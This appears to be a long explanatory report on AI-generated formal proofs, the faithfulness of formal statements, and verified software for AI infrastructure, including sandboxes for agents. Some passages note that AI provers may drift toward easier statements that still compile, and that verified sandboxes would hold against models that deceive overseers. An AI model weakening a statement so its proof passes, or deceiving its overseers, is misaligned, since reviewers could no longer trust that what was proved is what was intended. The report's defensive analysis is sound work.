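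AI-written code also varies widely in how easily others can reuse it. By Claude's assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements in the Fermat files repeat another word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Famous theorems such as Ribet's and Mazur's appear only in the special cases the argument needed, whereas Mathlib's reviewers would ask for the general theorems. Still, Buzzard said the proof's many layers show that AI-written formal mathematics is now solid enough to build on, and Claude's agents did build on it.

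Libraries that AI systems write for reuse look better. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions, and Axiom's proof of the classification used its definitions. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a 16-million-line library covering the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Each Lean declaration carries the tag of the passage it comes from, so a mathematician can compare a definition with the familiar text. Axiom says the work was possible only because the Lean and Mathlib communities had spent years building a library and the abstractions to organize it.

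AI may help most with upkeep. Every hour, a program looks for a recent version of Mathlib that Tau Ceti can move to, and AI workers repair whatever breaks. AINTLIB, a smaller number-theory library, uses four Claude accounts: one assigns tasks, and the others tidy, generalize and break up proofs. Regular small repairs still need funding, but they should be easier than the jump across several Lean versions that forced changes to a quarter of the Fermat proof files.

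### Libraries for computer science

Theorems about software need definitions too. A function in Lean is a mathematical object that maps inputs to outputs and has no built-in running time. To state that a sorting program makes at most a certain number of comparisons, someone has to define what counts as a comparison and how to count them. A theorem about the speed of Morrison's zlib would need a similar definition. To state that a program in another language is correct, someone must first define formally what programs in that language do.

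*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. The team includes people from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Stanford and Lean FRO. De Moura lists four aims: to formalize the foundations of computer science, such as models of computation and complexity; to develop ways of reasoning about code; to collect verified algorithms and data structures; and to support AI, for example with training data. The last aim makes CSLib a clear example of infrastructure that could serve both AI safety and AI capability.

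CSLib launched only in late 2025. People disagree about how much computer science belongs in Mathlib, partly because Mathlib's maintainers have limited time and may lack the expertise to review computer science contributions. A separate library needs its own reviewers, and CSLib's definitions will be as hard to audit as any other library's.

### What a funder still adds

Buzzard has a five-year British grant, running to 2029, to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The first phase was to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, but Claude has now proved the whole theorem. A funder who had paid only for the proof would have done better to wait. But Buzzard's team also writes general definitions and theorems, which people review before they go into Mathlib. Claude assessed its own files as at best a reference for that kind of work.

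Funders can still usefully pay people to choose definitions. MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* reports a grant to connect Mathlib with a huge database of number theory. The recipients will precisely define the database's contents and make its results available in Lean as unproved statements. This will make it possible to state many more problems, and anyone can then work on the proofs.

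Funding review looks like an even better use of money. The 5,600 lines behind the classification are equivalent to no more than a few dozen ordinary Mathlib contributions, so a small team of experts could audit them for a tiny fraction of what it cost to write the proof. The hard part is finding people who understand both Lean and the sporadic groups and are willing to do slow work that earns little credit. A funder can pay for their time and for training more reviewers. One possible recipient is the Mathlib Initiative, which received $5 million from Alex Gerko in 2025.

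Libraries also need maintenance for many years. Tau Ceti's contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, but the organizers say they "don't really have a budget" for reviewing it. They plan to have the largest contributors pay for the AI reviewers. The review rules are public, which helps, but the contributors with the most code to get accepted would be paying for its review. Independent funding would avoid this conflict of interest.

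The strongest reason to doubt all this is how fast AI is improving. AI systems already write libraries with usable structure, and within a year or two they may choose and audit definitions better than most experts. A grant for writing large amounts of formal mathematics is already hard to justify, since Axiom has shown that a company will do it on its own initiative. Paying outsiders to check the meaning of a company's theorem is easier to justify, because the company gains little from that check after announcing the result.

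## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

A proof checker takes the statement as given. Even when every definition in the library is right, whoever wrote the statement may have put them together wrongly, and the kernel has no way to detect that. On Xena, Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With different names and a slightly different layout, it is:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
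  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

The statement is that xᵏ + yᵏ ≠ zᵏ for all natural numbers x, y, z and k with k ≥ 3. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and x = y = z = 0 with k = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the conditions x > 0 and y > 0 makes it true.

### Too strong and too weak

Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem is a fairly safe error. It is stronger than the theorem and false, so the mistake comes to light when the proof attempt fails. The main risk is that someone refutes the misstatement and announces a refutation of the original. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof succeeds and doesn't reveal the mistake.

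*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem of calculus: a continuous function f on a compact set K, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a maximum somewhere in K. If K is not empty, the conclusion should be

∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

so that a single x beats every y. Swapping the first two parts gives

∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

Now x may depend on y, so choosing x = y proves the statement for any function. A checker would correctly accept this one-line proof, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a proof of the intended theorem.

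Lean's conventions cause mistakes that a mathematician may not expect. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent translated into Lean the claim that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's Mathlib library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation, but it does not contain the identity.

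The problem sets that developers use to score AI provers contain errors in both directions. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five of them and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, for example with a counterexample. Half were axioms in one release of one benchmark, and the count includes copies of the same problems, so it is not an error rate. The team also gave two provers 20 problems with certified defects, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that were too weak raised scores.

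### What OpenAI's Lean code states

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* described the code as formalizations of many of the proofs and promised more. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42% and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

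By November Buzzard had reported that, of about 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result.

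Buzzard doesn't accuse OpenAI of misleading anyone. The company never claimed that each file proved the main theorem, and his impression is that it published while some formalizations were unfinished. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the company says that the papers are at different stages of verification. Still, readers who see Lean code with a paper will tend to assume that Lean has checked the main result, which would be wrong for roughly one in eight of these papers. The 38 are also only the crudest mismatches, so the count would miss a subtle error in one of the other 250 or so statements.

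Lean code can also cover a paper's most important result but leave out much of the paper. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one such space exists. One is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the Lean proof does not cover the papers' further result that infinitely many exist.

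### Statements written before the proof

One good protection is to agree on the statement before anyone proves it, so that the prover cannot quietly choose an easier one. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection does this for open problems, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 7,559 statements in it, 1,642 of them open. When someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomial maps, a formal proof could target a statement already in the collection. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also used the collection's statement, changing only matters such as notation and imports.

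The statement can still be wrong. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the collection's version of problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement, since there seemed to be an issue with it. Two papers from 2026 give different accounts of what happened. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement had an unintended extra assumption, but that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it.

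Sometimes the original problem is ambiguous or incomplete. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had to work out the most sensible version of questions that Erdős left ambiguous. Attempts to formalize problem 978 showed that the published question needed several more conditions, which the informal version now includes.

DeepMind's collection has had 291 misstatements corrected so far, although experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. A later audit of 100 statements from an early release found 14 that did not match their source. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. In *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a separate benchmark, 22 of the 200 Lean statements needed repair. So perhaps one statement in eight or ten is wrong in careful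 collections, but only a few in a hundred are wrong in a way that would let a false success through.

### Writing down what a program must do

A mathematician usually starts from a sentence in a paper, whereas a programmer often starts from a vague request. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One user might want to keep a single 2, giving [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might want both removed, giving [1, 3, 4], and a specification has to settle which result is intended.

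Specification languages differ in the kinds of requirement they can express. Dafny can express preconditions, which limit the inputs a program must handle, and postconditions, which relate its outputs to its inputs. It can also express invariants, which are facts that must stay true while the program runs, for example that a transfer between two bank accounts never changes their total. Timing requirements such as "every request eventually gets a reply" are claims about a whole sequence of events, which TLA+ can describe. A deadline in milliseconds also requires a model of how long each step takes. A limit on the chance of failure requires a formal treatment of probability, which tools such as PRISM provide. Engineers therefore choose a language partly by the kind of requirement they care about most.

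Even a simple requirement is easy to get wrong. Here is a specification of sorting in Dafny, where the `ensures` line is the postcondition, followed by a program that meets it:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires only that the result r be in order. The program returns an empty list whatever the input, and an empty list has no two items that could be out of order, so Dafny verifies it. Requiring r to be as long as a would not help much, because a program could return a list of zeros. The missing condition is that r contains the same items as a, each the same number of times:

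```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

With both conditions, only programs that really sort will pass, though a hopelessly slow one still would.

Experts make this mistake too. Lahiri describes a GPT-4 specification, rated "strong" by expert reviewers, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty list would always satisfy it. The fix was to make the implication two-way, so that every common element must also appear in the result. *MutDafny* (2025) contains a similar case, a verified program that still verifies when a few lines are deleted so that it always returns an empty list.

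### Systems that nobody can specify

Sorting at least has a correct definition. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, a June 2025 essay from the formal verification company Galois, Mike Dodds argues that most software doesn't. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity in exchange for a verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler. That would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it, since a verified C compiler already exists. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, nobody could start, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is. Dodds thinks that for most systems, there is no precise and coherent specification to write.

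According to Dodds, the most useful specifications use fairly simple mathematics, help people reason about the system, and describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels (minimal operating-system cores) suit this kind of specification and are the famous successes of formal verification. Dodds calls them a tiny and very unrepresentative niche. Other systems have plenty of informal specifications, such as manuals, slide decks and user stories. Whatever an old system now does may count as its specification.

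The list of successes is weaker evidence than it looks, because compilers, kernels and cryptography are also where mistakes do the most damage, so people had more reason to fund proofs there. But the browser example is hard to rebut, and it matters more now than when Dodds wrote it. He assumed that expense was the only obstacle to verifying a well-specified system. AI has since cut the cost of proofs sharply, so missing specifications are now a larger part of the problem.

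Partial specifications can avoid this problem. Dodds's own example is the part of Rust that guarantees a program will not have memory errors. That guarantee does not describe what the program is for, and engineers could want it for a browser too.

Lahiri, at Microsoft Research, builds a research program on partial specifications. It aims to have AI turn what a user wants into formal statements at whatever level of detail is worth the effort. Tests, which give the right output for particular inputs, take the least effort. Conditions that the program checks while it runs take more, and logical conditions that a verifier proves for every input take more still. The most demanding option is to describe the whole task in a specialized language, from which a tool generates correct code.

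The most complete result so far is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of data formats. It has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats. But parsers are on Dodds's list of naturally specifiable systems, so 3DGen does not show that the approach would work for a browser. Lahiri lists side effects, concurrency and complex dependencies among the open problems.

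### Ways to test a statement

People can't compare a formal statement directly with an intention, so they check it in several ways against cases where they already know the right answer.

**Examples.** Suppose T is a set of tests, each a pair (i, o) of an input and a correct output. Lahiri asks two things of a specification S:

S(i, o) holds for every test (i, o) in T

S(i, o′) fails when a wrong output o′ replaces o

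For the input [3, 1, 2], the weak sorting specification accepts the correct output [1, 2, 3] and rejects the wrong output [2, 1, 3], but it also accepts [1, 2], which is wrong. With the second condition added, it rejects both wrong outputs. When this method was applied to specifications that people had already labelled, it found three with the wrong label and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. The method can miss a weak specification if nobody thinks of a wrong output that the specification accepts.

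**Wrong programs.** A good specification should also reject faulty code. *P³* (2026) describes making small changes to a working library that alter its behaviour, then checking whether the specification rules out the altered versions. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses real bugs from open-source projects, and each specification must reject the code as it was before the fix and accept the fix that the project adopted. All 1,709 faulty versions failed, but this was a condition for including a specification in the benchmark, so the perfect score doesn't measure the skill of whoever wrote the specifications. It does show that this kind of filtering can work on real software, though a specification that excludes one known bug may allow others.

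In mathematics, people can check a definition by proving sanity lemmas, which are easy facts that should follow from it. More than a third of DeepMind's collection consists of such supporting statements, and almost all of them have proofs. If an easy special case is false, a definition is probably wrong. DeepMind also runs AlphaProof on the open problems and looks closely at anything it proves or disproves, which mostly reveals misstatements. This works well for errors that make a problem too easy or impossible, but it is less help when a statement is hard, true and slightly different from the intended one.

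**Asking the user.** Lahiri's team built TiCoder, which has a language model write several candidate programs for a request and then looks for inputs on which they disagree. If someone asks for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering no means that the user wants each element once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but it is the most direct evidence here that a little human attention to ambiguous cases can help a lot.

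**Independent versions.** Two people or models can formalize the same claim separately, and a checker can then decide whether each version implies the other. Any two true statements trivially imply each other, so Zhang and colleagues also required each proof to use the statement it started from. They compared 183 pairs of translations, and Lean certified 113 as equivalent, including 67 pairs that looked different. A limited search for proofs left the other 70 undecided. One AI model produced all the translations, using different sets of tools, so the comparison would have missed any misreading that the model made every time.

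*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a simpler failure. One AI agent writes a formal rule for who is eligible for something, and another must independently write a program for the same rule, so that Dafny can check whether they agree. The second agent could call the first agent's rule inside its program. Dafny would accept that, but it wouldn't show whether the two agents understood the rule in the same way. The method therefore searches for such calls and removes those cases from the results.

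### When AI writes the statement too

Referees used to spend most of their effort on proofs. A kernel now checks proofs for very little money, so the scarce resource is people who can read a formal statement and know what it ought to mean. *AIProver* (2026) gives its AI system a routine that would suit a human reader equally well. The system goes through the English clause by clause and finds the part of the Lean statement that expresses each object, assumption, quantifier and conclusion. It then looks for anything in the Lean statement that has no counterpart in the English, a step people tend to skip.

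Human reviewers can misjudge whether a translation is faithful. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three reviewers judged the same translations, and pairs of them agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations. In two cases, the majority called a translation faithful, but a check in Lean confirmed that it contained an error.

AI systems have become much better at translating statements into Lean. In the same study, an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% also had the right meaning according to two AI judges. Human reviewers confirmed that real mistakes accounted for 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better without any tools. One AI judge accepted 83% of each model's translations, and a closer review of the 54 that compiled but that the judge rejected found real mistakes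 in only four. The judge was wrong about most of the rest, and some of the textbook statements were defective.

This is good evidence that the strongest models rarely mistranslate a textbook theorem. The overall error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

Better translators make AI judges less useful as a guide to where people should look. Suppose a share e of the translations is wrong, and a judge rejects a share f of the good ones and misses a share m of the bad ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

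e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10%, 79% of the judge's warnings are right when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are right when 1% of the translations are wrong. In the second case, a person checking the warnings would spend most of their time on false alarms, and the judge would still miss one bad translation in ten. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found something similar when they used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in benchmark problems. It caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

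All these tests measure unintentional mistakes. A model that has to deliver an accepted proof also has an incentive to state something easier, and one result suggests how this could happen without any intent to deceive. Letting the GPT-5.2 agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test for meaning. Agents that finished in one or two steps produced a faithful statement 83% of the time, against 11.5% for those that took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably take more steps, which would explain part of the difference, but repeatedly revising a statement until it compiles can also easily change its meaning.

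The best safeguard is to keep writing the statement separate from proving it. A person who writes the statement by hand may get it wrong, but the mistake is unlikely to be one that helps the prover. Where AI drafts the statement, a human can review it before any prover starts. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, 18 statements came from an AI pipeline, and one of the researchers checked each against the original problem. Such review is manageable for 18 statements, and mathematics has natural places to keep reviewed statements. It is much harder for software, where a single company may need thousands of specifications that nobody outside it has a reason to read.

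## Verified software and the systems that run AI

Unlike a theorem about whole numbers, a proof that a program meets its specification also depends on a mathematical model of the chip the program runs on or of the programming language. If the model is wrong, the program can fail even though the proof is valid.

### A program, a model and a proof

To find a name in a sorted list, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. It has to calculate the middle position from the lowest and highest positions that remain. Here is that calculation in Lean, with a specification and a proof:

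```
def mid (lo hi : Nat) : Nat := (lo + hi) / 2

theorem mid_between {lo hi : Nat} (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ mid lo hi ∧ mid lo hi ≤ hi := by
  unfold mid
  constructor <;> omega
```

The specification requires the middle position to lie between the other two. Since lo ≤ hi, the sum lo + hi lies between 2 × lo and 2 × hi, so half of it lies between lo and hi. The tactic `omega` proves simple facts of this kind.

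Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but a processor's numbers do. On a machine that stores numbers in 32 bits, a sum that reaches 2³² wraps round to 0. If lo and hi are both 2³¹, the machine stores their sum as 0 and calculates a middle position of 0. Java's standard library had a version of this bug for about nine years, and few lists were long enough to trigger it. A more accurate model of the calculation is

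mid(lo, hi) = ((lo + hi) mod 2³²) / 2

With this definition the theorem is false, so a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof. Calculating lo + (hi − lo)/2 fixes the program, because no intermediate value then exceeds hi.

A full model of a language or processor takes the same care over everything a program can do. It defines the state of the machine, such as the contents of memory, and how each instruction changes that state. For a precondition P and a postcondition Q, the theorem to prove is

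for every state s where P(s) holds, running the program from s ends in a state s′ where Q(s′) holds

Large proofs usually work in layers. If B(X) is the set of behaviours that X allows, the aim is to show that

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C source code) ⊆ B(specification)

so that the machine code can do nothing the specification forbids. Each ⊆ is a separate theorem. If both theorems use the same model of C, that model drops out of the trusted base, because the final result links only the machine code and the specification. The model of the processor stays in. No theorem can connect it to a physical chip, so engineers test it against real chips.

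### Proofs by hand

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. An Australian team finished its main proof in Isabelle in 2009. According to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C. The proof that the C meets its specification takes about 165,000 lines, and the whole development takes about 200,000, or 23 for each line of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years. About nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and a funder can pay for that kind of work once for everyone. The original proof assumed that the C compiler, some assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled kernel.

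CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, covers the step from source code to assembly code. It took about three person-years to build and has about 6,000 lines of compiler code, 4,000 lines defining what programs in each language do, and 32,000 lines of proof. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers on random programs and found that every one produced wrong code. In CompCert, they found such errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. This is good evidence that the proof removed a kind of bug that ordinary engineering had left in every other compiler they tested.

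DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. At the start, the programme's red team of hackers could easily take over its vehicles. Engineers then rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a quadcopter and Boeing's unmanned helicopter Little Bird, using seL4 and other high-assurance components. In 2015 the red team had six weeks to attack Little Bird, starting with access to one part of its computer system. It could not reach the flight controls. Much of the software on board was unverified, but the verified seL4 kernel kept the parts separate, so a break-in to one did not spread. A six-week attack by one human team is a mild test by 2026 standards, but the design is still the best argument for verifying a small core when the rest of the system is too large to verify.

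Few projects followed these examples, partly because of the initial cost and partly because proofs need repair when the code changes. When the seL4 team added a single feature, reply capabilities, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that constant change "sounds the death knell for verification", because proving a modified program might be as hard as proving the original. Tools that find proofs automatically have a similar problem. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services that code verified in Dafny can stop verifying after small and seemingly unrelated edits, and that engineers on a verified authorization system had to delay releases as a result.

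### What AI has changed

Donaldson turned to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks, because years of work on formal methods had produced little practical impact. He now thinks the AI models of late 2025 were a major advance, since a proof checker makes their bad attempts harmless. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reached the same conclusion and said he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handcrafted code.

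In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the usual defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had small test programs that pass arbitrary data to the library. The project turned the expected result of each test into a theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms, which amount to this for each of 239 test programs:

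for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

The theorems apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and run under a model of Linux with a fixed memory limit. Most servers and phones use x86 or ARM processors instead. The theorems don't cover library functions that the test program never calls, and they don't rule out wrong answers that don't cause a crash or a failed assertion. Claude also had to patch bugs in some of the libraries first. The theorems for those libraries apply only to the patched versions, so users can't rely on them until they install the patches.

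The ratio of proof to code has risen. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. If a line of C becomes roughly five instructions, that is about 170 lines of proof per line of code, which is seven times the figure for seL4, even though the property proved is much weaker. The proofs came to 180 million lines in total, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The ratio was a fair guide to labour when people wrote the proofs, but it now mostly reflects computing and storage, which cost far less.

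The stronger results concern what software does as well as how it fails. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that data format. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging service Signal. A person guided an agent that wrote the specifications in Lean, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. One property is that someone who steals a user's keys cannot read earlier messages, and another is that a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines and apply to the code compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture.

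EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, which uses only part of the library. The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side channels, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). A side channel leaks information indirectly, for example when an attacker learns about a key from how long a calculation takes.

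| Project | Lines of proof | What the proof establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | About 200,000 | The kernel's C code does what its specification requires | Compiler, some assembly code, hardware |
| CompCert | 32,000 | Compiled code behaves as the C source does | C programs whose behaviour the language leaves undefined, hardware |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 180 million | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB | Wrong answers, multiple threads, other processors |
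| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | 6.5 million | One-to-one Signal messages stay secret and authentic | Group chats, apps, key generation, side channels |

Nobody reads the 6.5 million lines, but the Signal result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model whose correctness the proof kernel cannot check. That is three times the length of seL4's C code. Some of it can be reused, since the model of AArch64 is the same whatever program runs on it. Anthropic is also publishing the trusted parts of its own project and has invited others to check them. A carefully reviewed public model of each common processor would help every later proof, but no single company gains much from paying for the review.

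AI should also make proofs easier to maintain. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs, and thinks the 1979 objection would be much weaker if they could keep proofs in step with code. But proofs about compiled code have a problem that seL4's original proof avoided. A new version of the compiler can change almost every instruction even if the source code stays the same. The Anthropic and DeepMind proofs are too new for anyone to know how much work it takes to keep them current for several years.

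### The layers underneath

The lean-zip project, Morrison's rewrite of zlib in Lean, built by ten AI agents, shows how much a theorem can leave unproved. The theorem that decompressing returns the original data covers only Lean functions. When the program runs, those functions depend on Lean's runtime, which is ordinary code without a proof. Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the July kernel bug, examined lean-zip on kirancodes.me and found a memory error in the runtime. The theorem was still true, but a memory error in the runtime can be as dangerous as one in the compression code.

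Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, in Rust and proving them correct with a tool called Aeneas. Rust strictly limits which parts of a program may change a piece of memory at any time. Aeneas uses those limits to translate the code into Lean functions that take old values and return new ones, so the people writing proofs hardly have to think about memory. The rewritten code runs without Lean's runtime, but the guarantee from the proofs depends on the Rust compiler and on Aeneas having translated the code correctly.

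Verifying the compiled program removes the compiler from that list, and works for code written in any language. The security firms Zellic and V12 have done this for a program on x86, the usual processor design in servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running the program, including code from glibc, the standard C library. Zellic calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V.

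*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports how one person, using consumer AI subscriptions, went from application code through a verified compiler to a RISC-V processor design and sent it for manufacture within five weeks. Only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells in the version Hickey measured came from designs that Lean's kernel had checked, and AI agents wrote the rest as ordinary hardware code. Tools other than Lean checked that the circuit matched the hardware code. Hickey is a formal-methods specialist, the compiler handles a small language, and the chip is modest, but CompCert and seL4 took expert teams years and did not extend to hardware.

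### Protecting AI systems

AI developers run their models on large amounts of conventional software, any of which may have bugs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page, summarizes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. The answer depends on the property to be proved, because some properties are much easier to state than others.

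Take the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The standard definition of secrecy is that what an outsider sees must not depend on the secret. An inference server, which runs a model to answer requests, cannot meet that definition because its answers depend on the weights. A workable specification is weaker:

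for every request q, the only thing that leaves the server is the model's answer to q

Formally verifying the software that runs an AI model can rule out a bug that lets an attacker copy the weights from memory. An attacker could still learn something about the model by asking it many questions, or bribe an employee with access.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the American policy research organization RAND, therefore treats verification as one part of a design to protect models from the most capable governments. The design divides the data centre into strictly separate parts, uses hardware that lets data flow only one way, and calls for formally verified protocols where the parts communicate. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. RAND recommends such centres for national security and emergency response, and says that existing technology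 is enough to build them. Fixed software also suits formal proof, because engineers do not have to keep redoing the proofs. This makes these centres one of the better uses of verification in AI security, though they would protect only a small share of AI use.

Networks between machines need protection too. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project, linked to RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up connections for WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted network links. The project was planned as a stress test, on a timetable too short for traditional methods. If the proof failed, the plan was to record in detail where the tools fell short. Success looks likely because the Signal result involved a similar problem on a larger scale.

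For customers who share a server, the natural requirement is isolation. If A sends request a, and B sends either b or b′, then A should see the same result in both cases:

result for A when B sends b = result for A when B sends b′

Real servers can violate this in ways that no one would call a bug. Many use prefix caching, which saves the work done on the start of a prompt and reuses it for other prompts that start the same way. A's answer may then come back faster if B has just sent similar text, and A could use the delay to guess what B wrote. A formal model that leaves out timing would not rule out this leak. Servers also process several customers' requests in one batch, and the results of computer arithmetic can depend slightly on the order of operations. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. B's request can therefore change the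 order of A's calculations and occasionally change a word in A's answer.

Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, will have to deal with such details. Donaldson and his colleagues aim to build inference software with machine-checked guarantees, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is paying for it. They are concerned about attacks that make a service unavailable and about leaks between customers whose requests share a chip. Donaldson points out that inference, unusually for a large system, has a clean specification. A transformer, the standard design for language models, computes each step as a definite mathematical function:

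next token = f(weights, previous tokens)

Strictly, f gives a probability for each possible token, and the server picks one. The proof would show that a fast server that uses caching and batching gives the results f defines. Because of rounding, the team must either fix the order of every calculation, which may slow the server, or specify how much error to allow. Either is far easier than specifying a web browser. The project began recently, so for now the case for it rests on its clear target and on what AI achieved with Signal.

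Isolation may matter most for AI agents, which run code and use tools without a person watching each step. The Little Bird design applies directly, with the agent in place of the compromised component. A verified sandbox could guarantee that an agent changes only listed files and contacts only listed addresses, whatever it is trying to do, and nobody would have to understand or trust the model. This seems to be the strongest link between verified software and AI safety, because the guarantee would hold even against a model that deceives its overseers.

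A proof that an agent stays within its permissions would not stop it from doing harm with the access it has. An agent that may send email can send a harmful email, and one that may submit code can submit a subtle flaw. If people give agents more permissions to make them more useful, the proof will still be valid but will protect against less. Verified inference has a similar limit, since a verified server would run a deceptive model correctly too.

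### Do proofs favour defenders?

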